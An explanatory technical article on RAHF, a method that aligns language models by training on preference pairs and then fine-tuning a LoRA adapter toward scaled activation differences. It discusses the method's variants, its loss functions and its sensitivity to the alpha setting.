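# Aligning language models by contrastive training on preference pairs and the activation differences it produces

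## What are preference pairs, activations and contrastive learning?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on a very large body of text makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but it can still give many different answers to the same question, some of them wrong, rude or dangerous. Alignment here means further training that makes the answers people want more likely. Most alignment methods learn from comparisons between answers and adjust the probabilities the model assigns to them. A smaller group of methods works on the numbers the model computes internally on the way to an answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of these, Representation Alignment from Human Feedback (RAHF). The group, from Fudan University,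 presented it at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. RAHF trains a model on better and worse answers until these numbers differ between the two, then builds that difference into a final model.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better. The better response is called "preferred" and the other "non-preferred", though many researchers call them "chosen" and "rejected".

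*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. A user asked who the South African president was. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered with a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. Zuma had left office in 2018, so accuracy alone could explain the choice, but the preferred answer is also longer and more cautious. The label records only which response the user preferred, not why, and this ambiguity affects every method that learns from such pairs.

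People usually find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, but human labels are still slow and expensive to collect at scale, so another model can do the labelling instead. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Two answers to the same prompt with different scores make a preference pair, and the resulting dataset yields about 340,000 of them. Liu and colleagues at Fudan trained RAHF on a cleaned version with one preferred and one non-preferred response for each prompt.

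In an example from Cui and colleagues, a user asked about the best time to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a 3 to a two-sentence answer, which it faulted for lack of detail. It gave a 4 to a longer answer that GPT-4 itself had written, and a 5 to each of two answers that were longer still. This one example is weak evidence that the scores reward length, but Cui and colleagues also warn that models acting as judges can favour certain lengths and styles. They asked three students to judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, where chance would give 33%. The students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 can therefore stand in for one person's judgment about as well as another person can, but the labels still contain a lot of disagreement.

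### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama-2-7B, the model in RAHF's main experiments, has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. A response of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers.

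Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part processes each position on its own. All the layers read from and add to a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

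Because of this additive design, researchers can intervene in a model simply by adding a vector of their own to the residual stream. Later layers read it just as they read the output of any earlier layer. According to Elhage and colleagues, information persists in the stream until some layer actively deletes it. Attention makes each hidden state depend on all the text before it, so the same response has different hidden states after an instruction to be honest than after an instruction to be dishonest. The response's tokens are the same in both cases, so RAHF can subtract one set of hidden states from the other.

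Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what hidden states contain. The probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products, and uses the total to predict whether some property is present, such as whether a statement is true. If a probe predicts well on new text, the property can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, therefore treat successful reading as evidence of correlation only. They require an experiment that stimulates or suppresses the activity and measures the effect to support a causal claim, and one that removes the activity to support a claim that it is necessary.

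### LoRA

Adding a vector changes a model only while the vector is being added. A permanent change requires changing the weights, the numbers set during training and used in every later computation. Retraining all of them takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer. It keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes with W + BA.

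A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. The adapter can then change the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions, but Hu and colleagues found this to be enough for many tasks. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. After training, developers can permanently add BA to W, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

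### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way of using preference pairs. Developers usually start from a model already fine-tuned on good example answers. They then train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single score instead of text. This training uses the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is σ(reward of the first − reward of the second), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, the language model generates responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model's weights to increase the reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model could drift into responses that exploit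 errors in the reward model. The procedure involves several models at once and can be unstable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that RLHF's penalised objective has an exact solution. The best model takes the probability that the starting model (the reference model) gives to each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this equation for the reward gives β times a log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio is the logarithm of the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so the extra term cancels when one reward is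 subtracted from the other, and the loss becomes:

loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of preferred response − log-ratio of non-preferred response])

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred response about 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model, a log-ratio of +3. The non-preferred response has fallen to about a seventh of its former probability, a log-ratio of −2. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the sigmoid was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. The loss depends only on the gap, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.47, even though both responses would then be less probable than before training.

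### Two kinds of contrast

Contrastive learning trains a model to score a matching example above a mismatched one, instead of fitting each example alone. In a typical image task, two altered copies of the same photograph match and a different photograph does not. Training moves the vectors for the two copies closer together and pushes the vector for the other photograph away. The usual loss, InfoNCE, exponentiates the scores and takes the negative logarithm of the match's share of the total. With a single mismatch it reduces to:

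loss = −log σ(score of the match − score of the mismatch)

The contrastive loss clearly resembles the DPO loss, and *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024) compares the two. Liu and colleagues list DPO among contrastive learning methods because of this resemblance.

The two losses share a form but score different things. *SemPA* (2026) explains that contrastive learning usually scores the similarity of representations, which are internal vectors, whereas DPO scores log-ratios of output probabilities. Hidden states change during DPO training because the weights change, but the DPO loss depends only on the output probabilities, not on the hidden states themselves. A contrast between hidden states specifies a difference inside the model but not which words the model will then produce, so researchers have to generate text to find out.

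RLHF's reward model falls between the two. In the simplest version that Liu, Shi and Sun describe, the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a final hidden state. Fitting it to preference pairs then amounts to training a linear probe on the hidden state of the preferred response minus that of the non-preferred one. This difference mixes everything that distinguishes the two texts, including their subject matter and length. RAHF instead compares hidden states for the same response under two conditions. It also uses both kinds of contrast. Its single-model version first trains with a contrastive loss that compares output probabilities, then subtracts hidden states.

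### Representation engineering

RAHF takes its handling of hidden states from representation engineering, the name Zou and colleagues gave in 2023 to a set of techniques for reading and changing a model's behaviour through its activations. They built on earlier work, including ActAdd, in which Turner and colleagues used differences between activations on individual prompts to represent a concept. The basic procedure runs a model on the same text under two contrasting prompts, such as one that asks for honesty and one that asks for dishonesty, and subtracts the second set of hidden states from the first. Researchers repeat this over a number of texts, often between 5 and 128, and take the main direction of the differences as a single vector for the concept. To use it as a steering vector, they multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the hidden states while the model generates text,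 leaving the weights unchanged.

Some of the evidence for this approach comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Zou and colleagues scored three Llama-2 chat models by the probabilities they gave to the answer options, the models averaged 32.3% accuracy. Choosing answers by reading a truthfulness direction in the hidden states raised accuracy to between 57% and 61%, depending on the texts used to find the direction. The researchers needed a few labelled examples to pick the layer and the sign of the direction, but the size of the gain still suggests that hidden states can hold information about an answer's quality that the output probabilities do not reflect. RAHF relies on a similar assumption.

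Steering has practical drawbacks. A fixed vector pushes every input in the same direction. Computing a new difference for each input works better, but requires extra runs of the model whenever it generates text. Zou and colleagues moved that cost into training with low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA). For each training example, the original model processes the text under a positive, a negative and a neutral prompt. LoRRA multiplies the positive-minus-negative difference by an intervention strength, alpha, and adds it to the neutral hidden state. If one number in the hidden state is 1.0 under the neutral prompt, 1.2 under the positive and 0.9 under the negative, an alpha of 5 gives a target of 1.0 + 5 × 0.3, or 2.5. A LoRA adapter then trains until the model reproduces such targets from the neutral prompt alone. The loss is the distance between the adapted hidden states and their targets,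 over the tokens of the response. (LoRA has a scaling constant of its own that is also called alpha and has nothing to do with this one.)

LoRRA needs no preference labels because its contrast comes entirely from the prompts. It can therefore only strengthen a distinction that the model already makes when a prompt names it. Honesty may well be such a distinction. Human preferences about answers are a looser mixture of accuracy, detail, tone and much else, and Liu and colleagues argued that a model without alignment training must first learn them from examples. They tested this claim by comparing RAHF with LoRRA.

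RAHF first trains one model, or a pair of models, on preference pairs until the preferred and non-preferred conditions produce different behaviour. It then runs the same responses under both conditions and records the difference between the hidden states. Finally, it trains a LoRA adapter to shift the base model's hidden states by a multiple of that difference.

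## How is a model trained to separate preferred from non-preferred responses?

RAHF has two versions. RAHF-SCIT creates the preferred and non-preferred conditions by giving a single model two different instructions, and RAHF-Dual creates them by training two separate models.

Both versions start with preference training because the model may not yet represent what people prefer. Zou and colleagues studied Llama-2 chat models, which had already gone through alignment training, but Liu and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned only on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations. They then used one part of UltraFeedback to teach it preferences and kept another to build the final model.

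Models may need less training than RAHF's first stage gives them. In *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, Liu, Bai and colleagues judged pairs of responses without human labels by comparing the probabilities a model gave them under contrasting prompts. On Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, this method performed better than reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace human ones. Contrasting prompts therefore carry some information about preferences even without labelled pairs. But picking the better of two answers is easier than supplying a direction for thousands of hidden states, so the result does not make RAHF's first stage redundant.

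A second motive is to protect against noise in preference datasets, which contain wrong labels and many dull or very short responses. Methods such as DPO train the final model directly on this data, while RLHF puts a reward model between the data and the final model. Liu and colleagues wanted similar protection without a reward model, so RAHF uses its first-stage models as the intermediary. This could plausibly reduce the effect of random errors, which have no consistent direction. It would not remove a systematic bias, such as annotators' tendency to favour long answers, because the first-stage models would learn that bias too.

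### RAHF-SCIT: one model and two instructions

For single-model contrastive instruction tuning (SCIT), Liu and colleagues wrote two instructions, each a short paragraph. One begins "You are a good, respectful and honest assistant" and lists 14 qualities that responses should have, such as being helpful, truthful, harmless, interesting and specific. The other describes a "bad, disrespectful and dishonest assistant" whose responses might be useless, fabricated, boring, offensive or vague. If a question makes no sense, the good assistant should explain the problem, while the bad one should answer anyway and share false information "when necessary".

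These descriptions fit the data loosely. Many non-preferred responses in UltraFeedback are acceptable answers that scored below another one. The two-sentence reply about vitamin D, which GPT-4 marked down for lack of detail, could easily be presented in training as the work of a dishonest and offensive assistant. Training therefore changes how the model responds to the instructions, and by the end the "bad assistant" text serves partly as a label for lower-scoring responses, regardless of its literal meaning.

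Each preference pair gives two training examples. The preferred response goes with the good-assistant instruction and the non-preferred response with the bad-assistant instruction. For each example the model computes two log-probabilities for the same response to the same user prompt:

P⁺ = log-probability of the response under the matching instruction

P⁻ = log-probability of the response under the opposite instruction

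The plus sign marks a match, not a good response. For a non-preferred response, P⁺ is the log-probability under the bad-assistant instruction. The printed loss for one example is:

loss = −P⁺ − log [exp(P⁺) / (exp(P⁺) + exp(P⁻))]

The term −P⁺ is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes the response more probable under its own instruction. The rest is the contrastive term. It falls as the response becomes more probable under the matching instruction than under the opposite one. Over a whole preference pair, the contrastive term pushes on four log-probabilities:

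| | Good-assistant instruction | Bad-assistant instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | up | down |
| Non-preferred response | down | up |

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that a response came from the matching instruction, given only the user's prompt and the response. This assumes that a fair coin toss chose one of the two instructions and the model generated the response under it. By Bayes' rule, the probability is exp(P⁺), the response's probability under the matching instruction, divided by exp(P⁺) + exp(P⁻), the sum of its probabilities under both instructions. The contrastive term is the negative logarithm of this fraction, which is the standard loss for a two-class classifier. Here the classifier has no parameters of its own, because its output is computed directly from the language model's probabilities.

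If a response has a log-probability of −40 under the matching instruction and −42 under the opposite one, it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable under the matching instruction. The probability under the matching instruction, as a fraction of the sum of the two, is 7.4/8.4, or 0.88, and the contrastive loss is −log 0.88, or 0.13. If the instructions made no difference, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. A log-probability is a sum over tokens, so in a 100-token response a gap of 2 averages 0.02 per token. Tokens therefore need to be only about 2% more probable on average under the matching instruction for the fraction to reach 0.88.

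If a response's text contains no clue to its label, the best possible prediction on new data is 0.5. If length predicts the label, the model can lower its loss by making long responses more probable under the good-assistant instruction. Scoring the same text twice removes the direct effect of length on the log-probabilities, but the model can still learn to use length as a cue.

### Did training include the supervised term?

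In their appendix, Liu and colleagues write that for the first stage of RAHF-SCIT they used the settings of an earlier method, hindsight instruction relabelling, but "omitted the supervised training loss". This suggests they trained on the contrastive term alone, although their loss equation also includes a supervised term. The appendix of an earlier draft has the same sentence, so it may describe what they did, or they may not have updated it when the equation changed. The settings also include small coefficients for entropy and for divergence from the starting model, but the equation has no term for either.

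The two readings describe quite different training. In the example above, the supervised term is 40 and the contrastive term is 0.13. These values exaggerate the imbalance, because training depends on how a loss changes, not on its size. The supervised term pushes P⁺ up with a constant strength of 1. The contrastive term widens the gap between P⁺ and P⁻ with a strength of one minus the fraction, which is 0.12 here and shrinks as the responses become easier to identify. With both terms, the model therefore mostly learns to imitate responses under their instructions, and the contrastive term makes a modest correction.

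With the contrastive term alone, the loss depends only on the gap between a response's log-probabilities under the two instructions. Log-probabilities of −400 and −402 give the same loss as −40 and −42, even though the response is vastly less probable under both instructions. A model trained this way could therefore distinguish responses well but write poor ones. That may be tolerable in RAHF, which uses this model only as a source of hidden states, and Liu and colleagues call it the "discriminative" model. But if the model became less fluent, its hidden states might reflect that. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose one of the two losses and should report which.

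### How the contrast differs from DPO's

DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, while SCIT compares the same response under two different instructions. Raw log-probabilities of different responses are hard to compare because longer text is nearly always less probable, so DPO measures each response against a reference model. SCIT doesn't need a reference model because it scores the same tokens both times.

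SCIT's contrast between instructions is similar to DPO's contrast between responses. Suppose the preferred response has log-probabilities of −40 under the good-assistant instruction and −42 under the bad-assistant one, while the non-preferred response, which is shorter, has −31 and −30. Each response is more probable under its own instruction, with log-probability gaps of 2 and 1, so the contrastive losses are 0.13 and 0.31. Using the model under the bad-assistant instruction as DPO's reference model gives log-ratios of +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the non-preferred one. The difference between them is 3, the sum of SCIT's two gaps. Unlike DPO, SCIT applies a separate sigmoid to each response and trains the "reference" too.

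A model can reach a low contrastive loss and still find the non-preferred response more probable. In the same example, under the good-assistant instruction, the non-preferred response has a log-probability of −31 and the preferred one −40, which makes the non-preferred response about 8,000 times as probable. The model has learned to make the preferred response relatively more likely when given that instruction, but not necessarily to write it. The relative change may be enough for RAHF, since its later stages extract the effect of the instruction and multiply it.

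### Hindsight instruction relabelling

The method behind SCIT comes from *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, a 2023 paper by Zhang, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. The method borrows an idea from robotics and other goal-directed learning. When a robot arm aims for one spot and reaches another, its movement still shows how to reach the second spot, so changing the goal afterward turns the failed attempt into usable training data.

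In hindsight instruction relabelling (HIR), an instruction sets the model's goal. The model receives a question with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and produces an answer. For example, one question lists nine objects and asks how many are fruits, and the right answer is six. If the model answers seven, a script detects the error and changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains on its answer paired with the new instruction, which the answer matches. Sampling and training alternate, so later rounds use answers from an improved model. After training, users give the model the correct-answer instruction.

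A model trained this way could ignore the instruction and give the same answer in both cases. Zhang and colleagues added a contrastive loss to prevent this. For each answer in a group of examples, the loss compares its probability given its own question and instruction with its probability given each of the other question and instruction pairs. The full loss adds the contrastive loss to the supervised loss with equal weight, along with a small entropy term that keeps the model's answers varied.

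Liu and colleagues made the comparison stricter in SCIT. In HIR, most mismatched examples also contain a different question, so a model can often match an answer to its source from the subject alone. SCIT keeps the user's prompt the same and changes only the instruction, so any difference in probability comes from the instruction. It also replaces the model's own answers with a fixed set of responses written by other models, which removes sampling from the first stage.

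HIR was originally tested on 12 reasoning tasks with the model FLAN-T5-large. The scores that Zhang and colleagues report for it average 68%, compared with 56% for training only on the model's correct answers and 35% for PPO. This supports the idea that failures labelled as failures are worth learning from, but it is weaker evidence for SCIT. A script can check the answers to the reasoning tasks, whereas a non-preferred response is only worse than one particular alternative and might have been preferred to another. Also, when Zhang and colleagues removed parts of HIR to measure what each contributed, they tested the entropy term, the smoothing of training targets and the use of partial answers, but not the contrastive loss. If the appendix to RAHF is right, SCIT kept that contrastive loss and dropped HIR's supervised loss.

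### RAHF-Dual: two models and no contrastive loss

RAHF-Dual is simpler. Liu and colleagues make two copies of the starting model and fine-tune one on the preferred responses and the other on the non-preferred responses. Training involves no special instructions. Each copy maximises the log-probability of its own responses:

preferred model: maximise the sum of log π(preferred response | prompt)

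non-preferred model: maximise the sum of log π(non-preferred response | prompt)

Here π is the probability the model gives to a response. Both objectives are ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Each model trains on only one kind of response, preferred or non-preferred, so nothing in its objective pushes it away from the other kind.

Much of what the two models learn is therefore the same, because both sets of responses answer the same prompts, mostly in fluent prose and in a chat format. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −50. After training, the preferred model might give −40 to the preferred response and −44 to the non-preferred one, while the non-preferred model gives them −43 and −41. Both models have made both responses more probable, but the preferred model's log-probability is 3 higher for the preferred response and 3 lower for the non-preferred one. SCIT's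 contrastive term enlarges the corresponding gaps between two instructions, but no loss in RAHF-Dual acts on the gaps between the two models. Only the next stage isolates the contrast, by subtracting one model's hidden states from the other's, which in principle cancels what they learned in common.

Liu and colleagues call the preferred model "a good guy" and the non-preferred model "a bad guy". The second name is misleading because the non-preferred model learns to imitate the lower-rated answers in UltraFeedback, many of which are reasonable, and nothing trains it to be harmful. If the two responses in most pairs are similar in quality, the difference between the models will be small compared with what they have in common.

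### Why the two models may not line up

Subtraction also assumes that the same position in a hidden state represents the same information in both models, which the objectives do not guarantee. Two networks trained from different random starting points could represent the same information in entirely different positions, and subtracting their hidden states would give nonsense. The two models in RAHF-Dual begin as identical copies and receive fairly light training, so their hidden states should remain largely comparable. Training can still introduce differences unrelated to preference. Two models trained on different samples of equally good answers would also end up with somewhat different hidden states for the same text.

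When Liu and colleagues intervened in layers near the top of the network instead of the middle, the performance of RAHF-Dual collapsed, while that of RAHF-SCIT fell much less. They argue that differences between hidden states grow with depth, so the same intervention strength disturbs the upper layers more. They attribute RAHF-Dual's larger drop partly to its use of two models, which represent the same input differently. RAHF-SCIT avoids this problem because both sets of hidden states come from the same weights, so any difference between them must come from the instruction. The use of two models is a plausible reason for the larger drop, but the comparison does not isolate it, since the two versions also differ in their losses and their use of instructions.

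### What each version costs to train

Both versions make two passes over the data at the same learning rate and batch size, and both apparently update all the model's weights, since the first-stage settings list no LoRA rank. They spend their resources differently:

| | RAHF-SCIT | RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Models to train | 1 | 2 |
| Responses scored per preference pair | 4 | 2 |
| Added instruction text in training | yes | no |
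| Trained models needed to compute a difference | 1 | 2 |

SCIT scores each response under both instructions, and the contrastive term sends gradients through both calculations. Each input also includes a paragraph of instruction. RAHF-Dual, the two-model version, scores each response once, with the model that trains on it. By this count, RAHF-Dual needs roughly half as much computation or less per preference pair in the first stage.

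The two-model method needs more memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a pair takes 28. Developers can train the two models one after the other, which keeps peak memory during training at that of a single model, but the next stage needs hidden states from both. In an earlier draft, Liu and colleagues described SCIT as having lower hardware requirements and costs, particularly in its use of GPUs. That description fits memory better than computation. In the same draft, they trained the two models with LoRA adapters of rank 16, which would let both share one set of frozen weights and remove most of the extra memory.

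RAHF-Dual's first stage may require even less additional training for a developer who already runs DPO, because the non-preferred model is the only extra model to train. Liu and colleagues used the preferred model as the reference model in their DPO comparison, and they trained it with the same settings as their supervised baseline.

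## How are activation differences collected and trained into the final model?

None of the weights from the first stage end up in the final model. Liu and colleagues go back to the base model and fit a LoRA adapter to it, using the part of UltraFeedback that they kept out of the first stage. The procedure for each example is:

1. Take a user's prompt and one response to it.
2. Run both through the first-stage model under the good-assistant instruction, and record the hidden state of each response token at the chosen layers.
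3. Run the same prompt and response under the bad-assistant instruction, and record the hidden states again. RAHF-Dual uses its preferred model for step 2 and its non-preferred model for this step.
4. Subtract the second set of hidden states from the first, token by token and layer by layer.
5. Run the text through the base model and add alpha times the difference to its hidden states. The results are the targets.
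6. Run the text through the base model with the adapter switched on, and adjust the adapter so that the hidden states move closer to the targets.

During training, developers have to hold the base model in memory alongside one first-stage model for RAHF-SCIT (about 28 gigabytes for the weights alone) or two for RAHF-Dual (about 42), unless they compute and store the activation differences in advance. After training, they can merge the adapter into the base model and delete the first-stage models.

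### Keeping the positions matched

Liu and colleagues use the same response in both runs because two different responses would have different tokens at the same position. If the twelfth token were "not" in one and "Paris" in the other, the difference in activations there would mostly reflect the two words.

However, the good-assistant instruction has 59 words and the bad-assistant instruction has 52, so the response would start several positions later in one run than in the other. Padding corrects this by adding dummy tokens, which the model's attention ignores, before the response in the shorter run. For example, if the text before the response takes up 120 tokens in one run and 112 in the other, adding eight dummy tokens to the second run gives each response token the same position number in both.

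### A different vector for every token

A 100-token response produces 100 differences at each chosen layer. Liu and colleagues call the result a "difference vector". Despite the singular name, RAHF's difference changes with the example and the token, unlike a typical steering vector, which is one average applied to all text.

Suppose the activation difference is (0.3, −0.2) at one token and (−0.1, 0.4) at the next. A steering vector built from their average, (0.1, 0.1), would push the activations at both tokens in the same direction. At the first token, it would raise the second number, although that token's own difference lowers it. Human preferences may well require different changes at different tokens, since a good answer might call for caution at a doubtful claim and more detail elsewhere.

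Fine-tuning can also build a fixed vector into the model's weights. *Representation Tuning*, a 2024 paper, reports that adding positive multiples of honesty vectors during generation made Llama-2-13b-chat's output more honest, and that negative multiples made it less honest. Fine-tuning the vectors into the model had a similar effect. That training used a loss based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. RAHF's loss, by contrast, sets both a direction and a distance for each token.

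When the final model generates text, its adapter computes a shift from the hidden states it receives, without access to the stored differences. It uses the same small matrices for every token. If the adapter cannot clearly distinguish two tokens that have different targets, it will produce a shift somewhere between those targets. RAHF's final model therefore probably falls between adding one fixed vector and reproducing the full set of differences. Liu and colleagues do not report how closely the adapter matched its targets, so it is hard to tell which of these the model is closer to.

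### Two sources of difference in RAHF-Dual

RAHF-Dual's two models never saw the special instructions in training, but Liu and colleagues add them at this stage. The preferred model reads the response after the good-assistant instruction and the non-preferred model reads it after the bad-assistant one. Two things therefore change at once, the model and the instruction. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the difference into two parts:

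effect of the instruction = preferred model with good instruction − preferred model with bad instruction

effect of the training = preferred model with bad instruction − non-preferred model with bad instruction

Part of the activation difference in RAHF-Dual comes from the instruction, which is the kind of contrast LoRRA uses. The rest comes from training the two models on different responses. Liu and colleagues did not measure the two parts separately, so RAHF-Dual's results do not show how much the second model contributes.

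One setting in RAHF-Dual suggests that the instruction matters. The adapter is trained on only the first 64 tokens of each response, because "the influence of the instruction diminishes" later in the response and performance drops. This makes sense because both runs contain the same response. By the hundredth token, the model can infer a good deal about the kind of answer from the text so far, and the instruction adds less. If the activation difference came mostly from the two models' training, a weaker instruction should matter less. The difference at later tokens may also include more of the accidental differences between the models, which alpha would multiply too.

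RAHF-SCIT uses up to 512 response tokens. Its first stage trains the model to make the whole response more probable under the matching instruction, which may make the instruction's effect last longer.

### The alignment loss

RAHF's loss has the same form as LoRRA's. For each response token and chosen layer:

target = base hidden state + alpha × difference

loss = distance between adapted hidden state and target

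A hidden state with only two numbers shows how this works. Suppose the base model's hidden state is (1.0, 0.5). The first-stage model gives (1.2, 0.4) under the good-assistant instruction and (0.9, 0.6) under the bad-assistant one, so the difference is (0.3, −0.2). With an alpha of 5, the target is:

(1.0, 0.5) + 5 × (0.3, −0.2) = (2.5, −0.5)

LoRA has no effect at first, so the adapted hidden state is also (1.0, 0.5), which differs from the target by 1.5 and 1.0. The mean squared error is (2.25 + 1.00)/2, or about 1.63. If training moves the hidden state to (2.2, −0.3), the gaps shrink to 0.3 and 0.2 and the error falls to 0.065.

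Liu and colleagues call their loss mean squared error, but the equation they print is the length of the error vector, without squaring. In the example, that length falls from 1.80 to 0.36. Both versions are zero when the adapter matches its targets, so the choice matters only when it misses them. Squaring gives the largest misses much more weight, so a few tokens with unusual differences can dominate training.

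The loss contains no term for the model's output text, not even one to keep it fluent. The final stage relies on the later layers to turn the shifted hidden states into better answers. It also relies on the first-stage model's hidden states corresponding to the base model's, because it takes the difference from the first-stage model and adds it to the base model's states. In an earlier draft, Liu and colleagues gave this as a reason to penalise RAHF-SCIT's first-stage model for moving far from its starting point.

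### Which prompt does the base model see?

The equation includes a prompt, p, for both the base model and the adapted model, but Liu and colleagues do not define it. The corresponding prompt in LoRRA is neutral, and Liu and colleagues' standard training format contains only the user's message and the response, which suggests that p is neutral too. However, when they later plotted hidden states from the base model and RAHF-Dual's final model, they gave both models the good-assistant instruction.

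The choice of prompt affects what the adapter learns. With a neutral prompt, it learns to produce the preferred shift when a user just asks a question. If the good-assistant instruction is used instead, the adapter learns to add a further shift to the instruction's own effect, and it might work less well for users who leave the instruction out. The arithmetic in the example is the same either way, but anyone repeating the experiment needs to know which text to put before the user's message.

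### Settings

Liu and colleagues took the target layers and alpha from earlier work on representation engineering instead of searching for the best values. Their main settings for Llama-2-7B were:

| | RAHF-SCIT | RAHF-Dual |
|---|---|---|
| Target layers (of 32) | every second layer from 10 to 20 | every second layer from 10 to 20 |
| Alpha | 5 | 5 |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 8 |
| Training steps | 500 | 2,500 |
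| Examples per step | 16 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.000009 |
| Response tokens used | up to 512 | first 64 |

RAHF-SCIT therefore trains its adapter on 8,000 examples and RAHF-Dual on 20,000. RAHF-Dual takes five times as many steps, but its learning rate is about 33 times lower. The number of steps multiplied by the learning rate roughly indicates how far training can move the adapter, and this product is nearly seven times larger for RAHF-SCIT. An alpha of 5 sets the same nominal target in both versions, but RAHF-Dual's adapter may fall further short of it.

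RAHF sets a total shift for each layer, so targeting several layers does not make the shifts accumulate. By layer 12, the residual stream already carries the shift from layer 10, and the adapter only has to supply the rest. If developers instead added one vector at layer 10 and another at layer 12, the second would add to whatever remained of the first.

### How far is too far?

An alpha of 5 is a large extrapolation. In the two-number example, the hidden state under the good-assistant instruction was (1.2, 0.4), and the target is (2.5, −0.5), well beyond what the first-stage model produced in either condition. An alpha of 1 would already shift the base model's hidden state by the full gap between the conditions, to (1.3, 0.3). An alpha of 10 would make the target (4.0, −1.5).

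Extrapolating makes sense if the difference points in a useful direction but is too small to change the model's behaviour much. But alpha multiplies everything in the difference, including parts that have nothing to do with preference. A large shift can also outweigh the original hidden state. In the example, the base hidden state has a length of 1.12, while the shift has a length of 1.80 at an alpha of 5 and 3.61 at an alpha of 10. Llama-2's layers rescale each hidden state to a standard size before processing it, so the original information makes up a smaller share of their input as the shift grows. The same problem applies to real hidden states, which have thousands of numbers, though the proportions may be very different.

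Liu and colleagues trained both versions at three strengths and tested them on AlpacaEval and the Open LLM Leaderboard. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 prompts, and GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Alpha | RAHF-SCIT: AlpacaEval wins | RAHF-SCIT: leaderboard average | RAHF-Dual: AlpacaEval wins | RAHF-Dual: leaderboard average |
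|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 55.8 | 73.7% | 56.1 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 57.3 | 87.0% | 56.6 |
| 10 | 67.5% | 57.7 | 70.7% | 55.7 |

RAHF is quite sensitive to alpha. On AlpacaEval, both versions do much better at an alpha of 5 than at 1 or 10. The drops at 10 are 16 to 20 points, and with 805 prompts, chance variation would account for only a few points. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses gave a win rate of 73.5%, and RAHF at an alpha of 1 or 10 only matches that or does slightly worse. Three values are too few to find the best alpha, which could be 3 or 7.

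Performance rises with alpha and then falls in three of the four columns, which fits Liu and colleagues' conclusion, but RAHF-SCIT's leaderboard average keeps rising. About 70% of its increase between alphas of 1 and 10 comes from TruthfulQA, one of the six benchmarks in the average, where the score goes from 45.8 at 1 to 52.3 at 5 and 54.0 at 10.

Differences in test format probably explain part of the disagreement. Five of the leaderboard's benchmarks supply the possible answers and score the probabilities the model gives them. A shift that makes every option less likely does little harm to the score as long as the right one remains the most likely. On AlpacaEval, the model writes the answer itself, and each token becomes part of its input, so a small distortion can grow over a few hundred tokens. Liu and colleagues also used a repetition penalty when generating text for the benchmarks,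 which may have hidden repetition, a common symptom of shifting a model's activations too far.

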